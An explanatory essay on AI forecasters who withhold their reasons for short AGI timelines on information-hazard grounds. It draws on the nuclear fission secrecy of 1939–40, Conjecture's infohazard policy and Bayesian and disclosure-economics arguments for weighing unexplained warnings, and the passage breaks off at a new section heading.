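# Withheld reasoning and unverifiable warnings in AI timeline debates

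## What does it mean to warn about AI without giving reasons?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually come with an argument, based on something like a trend in computing power or a theory of how learning works. But sometimes a researcher or an organisation announces that very powerful AI is probably near, or that a grave danger from AI is close, and declines to explain why, saying that the explanation would itself be dangerous to publish. People who hear such a warning have to decide whether to do something about it, such as change career, fund research or write a law, without being able to examine the case for it.

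Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, described a compact example in 2019, after a conversation with a colleague. An AI organisation was making three claims at once:

1. Artificial general intelligence will probably arrive within 20 years.
2. Many of the organisation's reasons for thinking so are secret.
3. They are secret because people who learned them could build the technology sooner.

Taylor did not name the organisation, but one reader guessed it was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had made its research secret by default the year before. Taylor also thought that much of the wider enthusiasm for short AI timelines was a scam.

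The three claims depend on one another. The third excuses withholding the reasons, and withholding them prevents listeners from checking the forecast. But the third claim holds only if the secret reasons are at least partly right, since a thoroughly mistaken theory of how to build a machine wouldn't help anyone build it. A listener who doubts the forecast therefore has little independent reason to accept the excuse, and the speaker can't answer that doubt by simply giving the reasons.

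### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though some definitions set a much higher bar. *Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of an AGI that could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human stepping in. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and "short" timelines put that moment within years, not decades. Two people who agree on every fact about the next decade can still give different dates for AGI if one has the billion-dollar company in mind and the other a competent office worker.

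The meaning of a "short" timeline has also changed. A 20-year forecast made in 2019 runs out in 2039. By April 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) pointed out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that even people with "long" timelines now expected human-level AI in the 2030s. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), however, traces how forecasts shortened and then lengthened again within about a year. Even so, the first of the three claims, which needed secret support in 2019, would sound fairly moderate today. This does little to vindicate the secret reasons, since other people have reached similar dates from public ones.

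The term for the danger in the third claim, "information hazard," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that arises from spreading true information, because the information may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Three of the many types Bostrom lists fit warnings about AI.

A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In AI, it would be the working code for a new way of training a model. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. A well-prepared developer might need only the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb, and the AI equivalent might be one sentence proposing that two known techniques would work well together. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to one possibility among thousands, which saves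 an adversary the search even when everything is already in print. Nonlinear, a charity incubator that compiled summaries of writing on the subject, gives the example of poisoned Tylenol capsules. Anyone could have poisoned them for years, and cases began to cluster once the press had publicised the method. A respected AI researcher would create this kind of hazard by remarking that some neglected line of published work was the promising one.

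Forecasters seldom have anything like a blueprint, so when they say their reasons are too dangerous to share, they are mostly claiming an idea hazard or an attention hazard. These claims are harder for outsiders to judge. It is easy to see why a pathogen's genome should be kept secret, but much less obvious that a remark about learning algorithms should be.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only *true* information, so a speaker who says "my reasons are an information hazard" has already assumed that the reasons are correct, which is the point in dispute. The definition also does not specify who suffers the harm. Bostrom includes both an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm will obtain a company's know-how, and an "enemy hazard", the risk that information will strengthen a hostile power. A company could therefore correctly call its trade secrets information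 hazards, although most people in debates about AI take the term to mean something more serious.

*Withheld reasoning* is evidence or argument that a speaker claims to have for a public conclusion but chooses not to publish. An *unverifiable warning* is one whose grounds the audience cannot examine when asked to act. They often go together, but either can occur alone. A scientist may keep an argument private without asking anyone to act. A scientist may also hide nothing and still give a warning the audience cannot check, because it comes from a feeling.

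### Four grounds for silence

The organisation in Taylor's example said that publishing its reasons would endanger the world by bringing AGI sooner, perhaps before anyone knows how to make it safe. Someone might say "I can't tell you" for at least three other reasons, and all of these reasons sound much the same to a listener.

Commercial secrecy is the most ordinary reason for withholding an argument. Firms protect what they know with patents, non-disclosure agreements and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving, as Bostrom notes, and AI firms have a lot to protect. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever said that today's models generalise far worse than people do, and Patel asked how one might build a machine that learns the way a teenager learns to drive. Sutskever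 replied that he had many opinions on that, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and this was one of them. He did not elaborate when Patel pressed him.

Sutskever says only that "circumstances" make the matter hard to discuss. The natural reading is that he is protecting a trade secret, since his company had raised $3 billion and elsewhere in the conversation he names its technical approach as the main thing that sets it apart from its competitors. But the company also has "safe" in its name, and he might equally think that the idea is dangerous in the wrong hands. The transcript doesn't show whether he had one of these reasons or both.

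A government can also keep the reasons for a warning secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's Claude models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Anthropic said in its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the results, and that the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. If a test found something alarming, Anthropic could pass on the warning but would know few of the details behind it.

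The last ground is intuition that the speaker cannot put into words. Sutskever provides an example of this too. Patel argued that the first company to build a human-like learner could set copies of it to work on every job in the economy, and so take the whole market. Sutskever granted that the argument was valid but rejected its conclusion: "my strong intuition is that it will not go this way." Asked later about research taste, he described a sense of beauty and simplicity that sustains what he calls a top-down belief. Such an intuition may be worth a lot coming from a co-author of some of the field's best-known papers, but he was not withholding any document that would explain it.

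Who could end a speaker's silence depends on the reason for it. A speaker who fears that sharing their reasoning would endanger the world can reconsider or confide in a colleague. An employee bound by a contract needs the company's permission, and an official needs the government's. Someone with only an intuition has no reasoning to share, so nobody's permission would help. When a speaker says "I can't tell you", it therefore helps to ask who or what prevents them. They can nearly always answer without giving away the secret, and the listener can learn from the answer whether anyone will ever be able to check the claim.

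### What exactly the speaker keeps back

A speaker can separately decide whether to withhold the conclusion, the kind of evidence behind it, and the evidence itself. Someone who hides the conclusion gives no warning and makes public opinion look calmer than it is. Most of the people in these debates who withhold their reasoning publish only the conclusion, though they could usually also say what kind of evidence they have without revealing the evidence itself.

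Sutskever has shared part of his reasoning. He publicly expects a system that learns as well as a human in "5 to 20" years. He points out that people learn quickly and robustly even in mathematics and programming, skills for which evolution cannot have prepared them. He takes this as proof that some better principle of machine learning exists, but he withheld the principle itself. A listener can still ask a neuroscientist whether the comparison with people is sound, or consider the possibility, which Sutskever himself raised, that human neurons do more computing than most researchers think.

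A forecaster could be more exact than that, and publish a probability along with the share of it that rests on private views. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 50%, and reaches that figure as a weighted average of two estimates. One is public: 20%, from base rates, meaning how often comparable technologies have turned up on time. The other comes from technical views that the forecaster will not disclose, and carries 60% of the weight. If *p* is the private estimate, then

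0.6 × *p* + 0.4 × 20% = 50%, which gives *p* = 70%.

The audience can now check the base rates line by line. It can also see that the hidden material raises the forecast from 20% to 50%, so it knows how much it is taking on trust. It learns that the private argument supports a forecast of 70%, but nothing about how to build anything. Real forecasters rarely combine their reasons this neatly, but even a rough split would be more useful than a bare number.

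Writers on biological risk have worked out similar forms of partial disclosure. The options Nonlinear lists include sharing only some of the information and sharing all of it with only some people. Another piece of advice in the same collection is to use invented technologies as examples or to argue a level or two more abstractly, since the case for concern often holds without the details.

Disclosing even the kind of evidence has a drawback, because saying that it is a result from neuroscience, or an experiment on a particular type of model, tells rivals where to look. Bostrom warns that concealment can also draw attention, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A speaker who worries about attention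 hazards therefore has some reason to be vague about the kind of evidence too. That reason is weaker if many others already work in the named area. Competitors already spend billions on scaling up language models, so saying that the evidence concerns scaling would tell them nothing new.

### Why timelines are an awkward case

With most dangerous knowledge, people can easily give reasons for a warning without revealing the dangerous part. A virologist can argue that a certain family of viruses might cause a pandemic by citing death rates and past outbreaks, without publishing a genome that someone could use to make one of the viruses.

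The best reason to expect a technology soon may be an account of how to build it. Charts would help a little to convince a sceptic that AGI is ten years away and not fifty, but a description of the missing pieces and a demonstration that they fit together would be much more convincing. That is also the information a competitor would most want.

People who test AI systems face a mild version of this problem. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* discusses the work of ARC Evals (since renamed METR), which measures whether language models are becoming capable enough to be dangerous. A test score means little unless readers know what tools and instructions the testers gave the model, and those details may themselves be small improvements on the state of the art. The post treats the results as hard to separate from these details, but still favours publishing more,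 on the view that society handles the risks better when it knows what the systems can do. That seems right for small improvements.

The choice between sharing and withholding reasons is harder if, as Byrnes thinks, a single insight could take someone most of the way to superintelligence. He expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm more like the brain's than like today's language models, and guesses that once such an algorithm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He argues that both options would then be bad. Revealing how the algorithm works would make the jump to superintelligence even more abrupt, while keeping it secret would leave the public unable to assess the risk and most safety researchers unable to work on it. Many of his colleagues reject the premise, and Byrnes himself estimates that more than 95% of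 people in AI safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models. But the size of the dilemma depends on that premise, so a listener who wants to judge whether secrecy is reasonable has to form some view on how AI will develop, which was the subject of the secret argument.

Even a conclusion stated without reasons can reveal a little information. Bostrom observes that demonstrating a nuclear bomb was possible made others more likely to try to copy it. Sutskever expects the same of AI. He told Patel that when one company releases a new kind of learner, its rivals will not know how it works, but they will know that something different is possible, "and that is information." A forecast is much weaker evidence than a finished product, and it reveals information only to the extent that people believe it.

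The awkwardness has limits, though, because plenty of the evidence about timelines doesn't reveal how to build more powerful AI. The 80,000 Hours account of 2025 draws on published work from METR, the research group Epoch AI and the forecasting site Metaculus, and such material led people to move their dates both earlier and later. Byrnes takes a middle way. He points to the human brain as proof that a compact and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and can say so in public because he does not know how the algorithm works. The weakness of this kind of argument is that it gives no date. Byrnes offers "probably 5–25 years" and adds "who knows really"; Sutskever, also reasoning from the human brain, says 5 to 20. Narrowing either range much would require knowing which pieces are missing and how close anybody is to finding them, which a cautious speaker would keep back.

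## When is it right to keep the reasons secret?

In the discussion beneath Taylor's post, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute briefly defended keeping such reasons secret, stressing that the view was personal. The employee argued that if a forecaster thinks AGI is near because technologies X and Y would fit together neatly, saying so makes it more likely that somebody will combine them, which may bring AGI sooner. The employee compared this to the early days of nuclear physics, when openly discussing whether a bomb was possible would have had drawbacks and secrecy was sensible.

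Spelled out, the defence has four premises:

1. The reason names a route to the technology.
2. Someone able to follow the route does not yet know it.
3. Publication would speed that person up.
4. The harm of the speed-up exceeds the value of public scrutiny.

If any of them fails, the forecaster has no good safety reason to keep quiet.

### Reasons that name a route

Many reasons for a forecast don't involve a specific route to advanced AI. In a 2021 discussion on a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, one participant distinguished saying "timelines are short" from saying "timelines are short because of such-and-such". The first seemed harmless to the participant, and the second seemed risky only if the speaker named an obscure line of research or gave new evidence for one that most people knew about and doubted.

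Another participant doubted that the risky cases ever arise. A forecaster can't give away the path to AGI without knowing it in some detail, and hardly anybody knows it that well. If someone did, others would probably be close to discovering it too.

A reason can be dangerous without being a complete plan if it supplies a piece that others lack. In nuclear physics, no single discovery showed anyone how to build a bomb, but some supplied a missing piece.

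### The physicists who tried it

Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed the story from the physicists' papers and interviews, starting with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about nuclear explosives since the early 1930s. In 1935 Szilard urged British physicists to share dangerous results only among laboratories in a few friendly countries. They were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money, because he had taken out a patent.

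In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms, and a chain reaction might follow. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

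Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, promising a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but gave way to the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard and his friends then won promises of support from a laboratory in Washington, the editor of the *Physical Review* and two prominent British physicists. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

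Joliot refused. His team needed to publish first to get funding for nuclear power, and they found it hard to believe that every laboratory would honour an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They had also read a news release with the false claim that an American team had already announced their result. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5).

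Publishing the paper clearly made people move faster. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. German scholars met to set up a "Uranium Club" on 29 April, a week after the paper came out, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

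Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it low enough to make carbon suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, eventually made the same request. Later that year, German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They switched to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

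That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the sensitive ones to a limited group, and he expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so that their authors would get the credit. Within a few weeks the arrangement covered all American fission research, and the government played no part in it.

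The secrecy also had drawbacks. British scientists, and the French who had fled to England, dismissed carbon too, and the hidden figure could have corrected them. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Abraham Pais, 1990) describes how he noticed that recent American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission. He inferred that scientists there were working on something secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to press for Soviet work on uranium. That November, Stalin decided to start a project. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, believed the letter may have played some role, though nobody is sure what changed Soviet minds.

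So the precedent supports only a narrow kind of secrecy. Physicists already knew that carbon was a candidate, but the Germans lacked one reliable measurement, which only a few laboratories could make. A forecaster with a theory about learning algorithms usually has no measurement to withhold.

### Does anyone need the hint?

To know whether publication would help a rival, a forecaster has to guess what the rival already knows and how long it would take them to find out the rest. For the atomic bomb, it did not take very long after the war. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts how William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they learned. They had the advantage of knowing that it worked. They started from the official report and extrapolated into what Physics Today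 calls "dangerous territory" wherever their own knowledge allowed. By early 1946 they had a manuscript.

In a smaller example from AI, a participant in the 2021 discussion had thought, in about 2014, that a song plotted by frequency is basically an image, so existing tools for altering images might work on music. The first similar paper this person knew of appeared in 2018. Even in hindsight, the participant couldn't say whether a blog post in 2014 would have led to such work sooner. It might have done so by years, but companies with large music libraries had commercial reasons to avoid the research, and the idea may not have been very good.

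The person who opened that discussion thought it highly unlikely that public talk about timelines, at least among people worried about AI safety, had noticeably affected when AI would arrive. One person who replied disagreed, saying that talk of short timelines had led to research on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves as its developers add data and computing power. They said this research had some influence on OpenAI's decision to build much larger models, which sped up progress by "a decent amount". This is the most direct claim of harm in the debate, but it is one person's impression, and nobody has measured either link. The same person still guessed that public discussion did more good than harm.

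Andy Jones's essay *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020) is a better test of the case for silence. It appeared just after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that cost an estimated $5 million in computing to train and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Jones compared this with the roughly $100 billion a year that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent on research and capital investment. Jones concluded that a company could afford a model 100 times larger right away, and expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects within months. It is hard to imagine a timeline argument that fits the case for silence better, because Jones identified a route to more capable AI, said which companies could take it and showed that they could afford it.

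In a long comment under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, one reader argued that OpenAI's rivals had the money to copy it and lacked only the courage to act on their beliefs. Another worried about drawing more attention to the comment because it amounted to a persuasive essay for competing with OpenAI. A third answered that technology executives would wonder anyway why a competitor had something they didn't. The reply was that carmakers had known for 15 years that electric cars were the future and had still been slow to build them.

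The forum's curator weighed the hazard most openly, considering whether promoting the essay would encourage companies to scale up without concern for safety. After talking to others, the curator promoted it anyway. The essay's view was already fairly common among machine learning researchers, and the essay had spread well beyond the forum. It also paid more attention to safety than its eventual replacement probably would.

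Nine months later Jones admitted, in the comments under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, that events had fallen well short of the forecast and that convincing the people with the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". In 2022 one of the commenters reported that both of Google's AI laboratories had moved enormously towards scaling, after two years in which making models bigger had kept working. As far as anyone can tell, the results persuaded the companies and the essay had little influence.

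A researcher in a later discussion on the same forum argued that ideas for improving AI are plentiful, but knowledge of which ones are right is scarce and valuable. Most people ignore such ideas unless they come with strong evidence or a famous supporter. If this is right, a forecaster who has run an experiment and seen X and Y work together has a real case for silence, much as Fermi had with carbon, while one who only suspects they would work together has a weak case.

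### Weighing the speed-up against scrutiny

Suppose the first three premises have some chance of being true. Write *q* for the probability that the hidden theory is right, *s* for the probability that publishing a correct theory would lead a capable developer to act on it sooner, *H* for the harm of that speed-up and *V* for the value of public scrutiny. Treating a wrong theory as harmless, silence is the better choice when

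*q* × *s* × *H* > *V*.

If the harm is 100 units, the value of scrutiny is 4 and *s* is 10%, the forecaster should keep quiet when *q* is above 40%. Someone who is 90% sure of the theory expects 9 units of harm from publishing and stays silent. An outsider who gives the same theory a 10% chance expects 1 unit and wants it published. They agree on the rule and the danger, and disagree only about whether the theory is right.

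One participant in the discussion beneath Taylor's post made a similar point against secrecy, arguing that disclosure does less harm the more likely the forecaster is to be wrong, and that forecasts about technology are usually wrong. The participant also saw no reason why safety researchers would be better than thoughtful machine learning researchers at predicting how AI will reach human level. The institute's employee mostly agreed, and singled out the point that sharing doubtful thoughts does little harm.

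The same critic cited a precedent from AI safety. About 20 years earlier, writers could have suppressed the idea that an AI might improve itself repeatedly and very quickly, for fear of inspiring someone to build one. The critic thought they were clearly right to make the arguments public, because few people would have worked on the danger if nobody had described it.

But if *H* is 10,000 because the speed-up might contribute to a catastrophe, the threshold for *q* drops from 40% to 0.4%, and under the rule a forecaster should stay silent about almost any theory that isn't plainly silly. A forecaster can always reach that result by imagining a bad enough outcome. It is better to check *s*, the chance that anyone would act on the information. The history of the overhang essay suggests that *s* is much lower than 10% for a bare idea.

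### Explaining the silence

A forecaster who keeps quiet may find it hard to explain why. In the discussion beneath Taylor's post, one commenter imagined a researcher, Alice, whose reasons for thinking a topic dangerous make sense only to someone who understands it. She can't explain why she is withholding the information without revealing it. A sceptic can publish every argument that the topic is harmless, but Alice can't publish her best reply. The commenter worried that listeners would then punish honest researchers for having knowledge they can't share.

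An opponent replied that secrecy about some technical details was acceptable, but that it was absurd to refuse even an abstract argument that a topic is dangerous, since speakers can always use historical or hypothetical cases. The institute's employee objected that abstract arguments also reveal information. Urging special care over biology, for instance, implies something about how its risks compare with those of other sciences. The employee also gave an everyday example of reasons for privacy that are themselves private. A student who hopes to advise governments may hide an unpopular opinion, and announcing a wish to hide opinions on that subject would defeat the purpose.

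This regress is real, but it usually stops early. The employee had already used two unnamed technologies, X and Y, to explain why timeline arguments can be dangerous.

A rival may also infer people's secret reasons from their actions. The employee's example was the Space Shuttle, which American officials justified as a cheap way to launch satellites, though it plainly wasn't going to be one. Soviet planners assumed that the Americans were rational, inferred a secret purpose and built a copy to be ready for it. If there had been a secret purpose, the employee suggested, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't.

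The Space Review's *Target Moscow* (2020) describes a 1976 study by two Soviet mathematicians, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze. They calculated that the Shuttle was no better than ordinary rockets at reaching orbit or manoeuvring there. Its one advantage was that it could steer about 2,000 kilometres off its path during descent, enough to return to its launch site after a single orbit. The Pentagon had asked for this ability. From that they worked out a mission in which the Shuttle would dive into the atmosphere, drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow and climb out again. They overlooked that its cargo doors were on top and could not open during re-entry.

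The Soviet government approved its own shuttle, Buran, on 17 February 1976, nine days before the first version of this study came out, although many accounts credit the study with that decision. *Target Moscow (part 2)*, in The Space Review, established this from the documents. The suspicion was older than the study and more widely held. At least one other Soviet institute also took the savings for a cover story, and the decree ordered Buran partly to counter an adversary's military use of space. The American shuttle had no hidden bombing mission, and the Americans, in the magazine's phrase, "were lying to themselves" about the savings.

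People who sense a secret may spend heavily in response, even when they guess its content wrongly or there is no secret. An AI organisation that hints at a hidden route to AGI could lead others to search for it at similar expense, a risk that defenders of secrecy seldom consider.

### Conjecture's rules

Few organisations have turned these considerations into working rules. The AI safety company Conjecture published its internal policy on information hazards in 2022. The policy covers only information that could accelerate AGI, and explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Staff must presume that new code or techniques for training networks faster are hazardous. They must also keep quiet about using, or being interested in, a published technique for that purpose, because the company's interest would draw attention to it.

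The company classes every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, and only named groups may know about a private one. An appointed coordinator has access to everything and settles doubtful cases. Access is limited because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90%, to 4%.

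Making a project secret is much easier than making one public. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. A private project can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. These rules suit a company that believes leaks could be catastrophic, but they let staff hide an idea before anyone has tested whether it meets the four premises.

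Conjecture also gives staff mixed guidance on honesty. Under the policy, staff who are asked directly should admit that they are observing a secrecy policy and explain why. The accompanying best-practice notes advise that it is usually "easier and safer to avoid implying the existence of infohazards" and to talk about other work. An employee could follow both by changing the subject until somebody asks outright, but an outsider who doesn't know to ask would never learn that the company was withholding anything.

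Such rules bind only the people who accept them, and researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes a norm for such cases ("exfohazardous" describes information that does harm by spreading rather than by hurting the person who learns it). Under this norm, if someone tells you an idea they consider dangerous, you keep it to yourself, even if you think it trivial, until you would have known it anyway. This exception prevents people from shutting down discussion of an ordinary topic by declaring it dangerous. The norm makes it safer to confide in people who disagree with you, though it relies on them to judge honestly what they would have worked out alone.

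Conjecture found short timelines consoling in one respect, because a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. Others might take short timelines as a reason to worry less about secrecy, since AGI will come soon whatever anyone publishes. In a later web forum essay, a writer who wanted nearly all AI research kept among trusted safety researchers rejected this type of excuse, arguing that if a ship has 85% sailed, you still shouldn't help it to 87%. Arithmetic supports this point, since a hint that brings AGI forward by three months uses up a twelfth of the remaining time if AGI is three years away, and only a fortieth if it is ten years away.

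But short timelines also make secrecy more harmful, because safety researchers have less time to find their own mistakes. One critic of the essay replied that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking in paranoid secrecy.

### Publishing the forecast and the hidden share

The critic who argued that sharing doubtful ideas does little harm also proposed a compromise of publishing a full probability distribution over dates and stating how much of it is based on private views. The earlier example, with its 60% weight on private views, did this for a single date.

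Readers learn more from a distribution than from a single figure. Suppose the public evidence alone supports a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, 30% by 2040 and 50% by 2060, but with the hidden reasons included, the forecaster's estimates are 10%, 60% and 70%. The hidden reasons make no difference to the 2030 estimate and add 30 points by 2040, so they must concern something that the forecaster expects to mature in the 2030s. Readers can then ask what they should expect to notice by 2035 if the forecaster is right.

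According to the proposal, declaring which types of reasoning one finds persuasive does very little harm, and publishing the base rates does a little, since a clearer picture of the field also helps people who are building AI. Changes to the forecast could reveal more. If the hidden share jumps from 20% to 60% in the week after a certain paper appears, rivals will know to read that paper. A forecaster could make the connection less clear by updating only once a year.

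The risk from a forecaster's prominence is harder to avoid. A participant in the 2021 discussion thought ordinary timeline posts were harmless, but made an exception for a famous AI researcher or politician announcing that a focused project could build AGI today. Such a statement might help start a race even if it gave no reasons. Very few forecasters have that much influence, and the rest could publish their timeline distributions now.

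## How far should a listener believe an unexplained warning?

A listener who can't examine a speaker's reasons can still treat the warning as evidence, as people do with a smoke alarm. Anyone who knows how often the alarm goes off for a fire and how often for burnt toast can work out how worried to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, applies to human speakers in the same way.

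Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some threat from AI is real. A researcher then warns of it and won't say why. The listener thinks this researcher would warn with probability 0.6 if the threat were real, since even a good researcher might miss it, and with probability 0.2 if it were not. In 1,000 situations like this, the threat would be real in 100, and the researcher would warn in 60 of them. In the other 900 there would be no threat, and the researcher would warn in 180. So 60 of the 240 warnings would be correct, and the listener should now believe in the threat with a probability of 25%. As a formula,

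(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

The answer depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, the probability that the researcher would warn of a threat that isn't real, which is 0.2 here. Belief would rise to 57% if that rate were 0.05, but only to 12%, hardly more than before the warning, if it were 0.5. Skill at spotting real threats matters much less. A researcher who never missed one but still had a false-alarm rate of 0.2 would raise belief only to 36%.

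Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the threat is real than if it isn't. Here it is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the warning triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used the same ratio to define when one piece of news is more favourable than another, and called news neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth. A warning from a famous expert who would have given it in any case is neutral news, and the listener should ignore it. If the researcher in the example had looked into the threat and said nothing, that silence should have lowered the listener's belief from 10% to about 5%.

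### Estimating the false-alarm rate

Someone who reads a published argument can look for mistakes in it. When the argument is secret, the listener has to judge the speaker instead, and guess how often the speaker would honestly misread the evidence or exaggerate it for money or attention. A track record would help. Meteorologists find out within days whether a storm came, so anybody can count their false alarms. Few people have issued enough unexplained warnings about AI to have a track record, and many of those warnings concern events that are still years away.

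A listener who is unsure of the rate should be more sceptical than they might expect. Suppose 0.05 and 0.5 seem equally likely. These rates lead to beliefs of 57% and 12%. The correct belief is about 20%, which comes from averaging the rates and then applying Bayes' rule. Averaging the two beliefs instead gives about 34%, which is too high because it ignores what the warning suggests about the speaker. A speaker with the higher rate gives many more warnings, so hearing one suggests that this speaker has the higher rate.

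Listeners also tend to hear from the people who warn and not from those who looked and found nothing. Suppose ten researchers judge a threat independently, and each has a 60% chance of warning if it is real and a 20% chance if it is not. If there is no threat, the chance that at least one of them warns anyway is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A listener who thought the threat 10% likely, and who learns only that some expert has warned of it, should therefore raise that estimate to just 11%. To learn more, they would have to find out how many others had looked.

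### Counting the same evidence twice

Two warnings can be much stronger evidence than one. If two researchers reach their views independently, and each warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 9:9, and belief rises from 10% to 50%. But if both rely on the same confidential experiment, and each would warn whenever the other did, the second warning adds nothing and belief should stay at 25%, where the first warning put it.

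Listeners usually can't tell whether several warnings rest on the same evidence or on separate evidence, because the source is also secret. The researchers giving the warnings may not know either. Two people can each truthfully say they have seen alarming evidence they can't discuss, without realising that it is the same evidence.

If the listener starts out thinking that the two people are equally likely to share a source or to work separately, belief in the warning should rise to 31%. That is closer to the 25% that would be right for a shared source than to the 50% that would be right for separate work, because two people with one source always agree and so produce joint warnings more often. Once both have warned, the chance that they share a source rises from 50% to 77%.

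It would help to ask the researchers whether they formed their views before they spoke to each other, and whether they ran an experiment themselves or heard about someone else's. They could usually answer these questions safely.

A listener can also count public evidence twice. A forecaster's private case for short timelines probably includes some of the public trends in computing power and test scores. A listener who has already shortened their timelines because of those trends shouldn't count them again when the forecaster announces a conclusion. This is another reason for forecasters to state how much of a forecast rests on private views.

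### Why silence can look like weakness

Speakers choose whether to explain a warning, and that choice helps a listener judge it. If people with good evidence normally publish it, those who don't publish probably have poor evidence. Economists worked out this argument in the early 1980s, mostly for sellers who know more than their customers.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. For the same reason, if the seller says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly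 six.

The argument also works in stages, through a process economists call unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal their grades. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 want to reveal theirs too. This continues until silence implies a 2.0.

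Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data about a product but can't falsify it. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman holds back is as bad as it could be, so his best strategy is to reveal everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only some of the data. The salesman then presents the best items, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one presented. When a forecaster publishes three arguments for short timelines and mentions several more, readers can likewise infer that the others are no stronger than the weakest of the three.

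This reasoning would make the secret reasons of the organisation in Taylor's example worthless if it applied directly, but it depends on conditions that AI forecasts rarely meet. Grossman's seller can describe the goods at almost no cost, and buyers can check the description. Milgrom's buyers can even verify a salesman's claim to have reported everything.

Grossman recognised that some knowledge can't be explained briefly. A doctor would have to teach a patient something like four years of medical school to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could verify that. Many technical arguments about AI are similarly hard to explain, even when they contain nothing dangerous.

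Grossman proposed that when buyers can't check a product's quality, the seller should offer a warranty on something they can observe. A buyer may not be able to judge how well a car is built, but can tell when it breaks down, and will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A forecaster could similarly promise to pay a large sum if AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, without revealing anything about how to build it. But the promise might not be settled until 2040, so a listener deciding what to do in 2026 would have to judge the forecaster by the size of the sum.

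### When silence is costly to break

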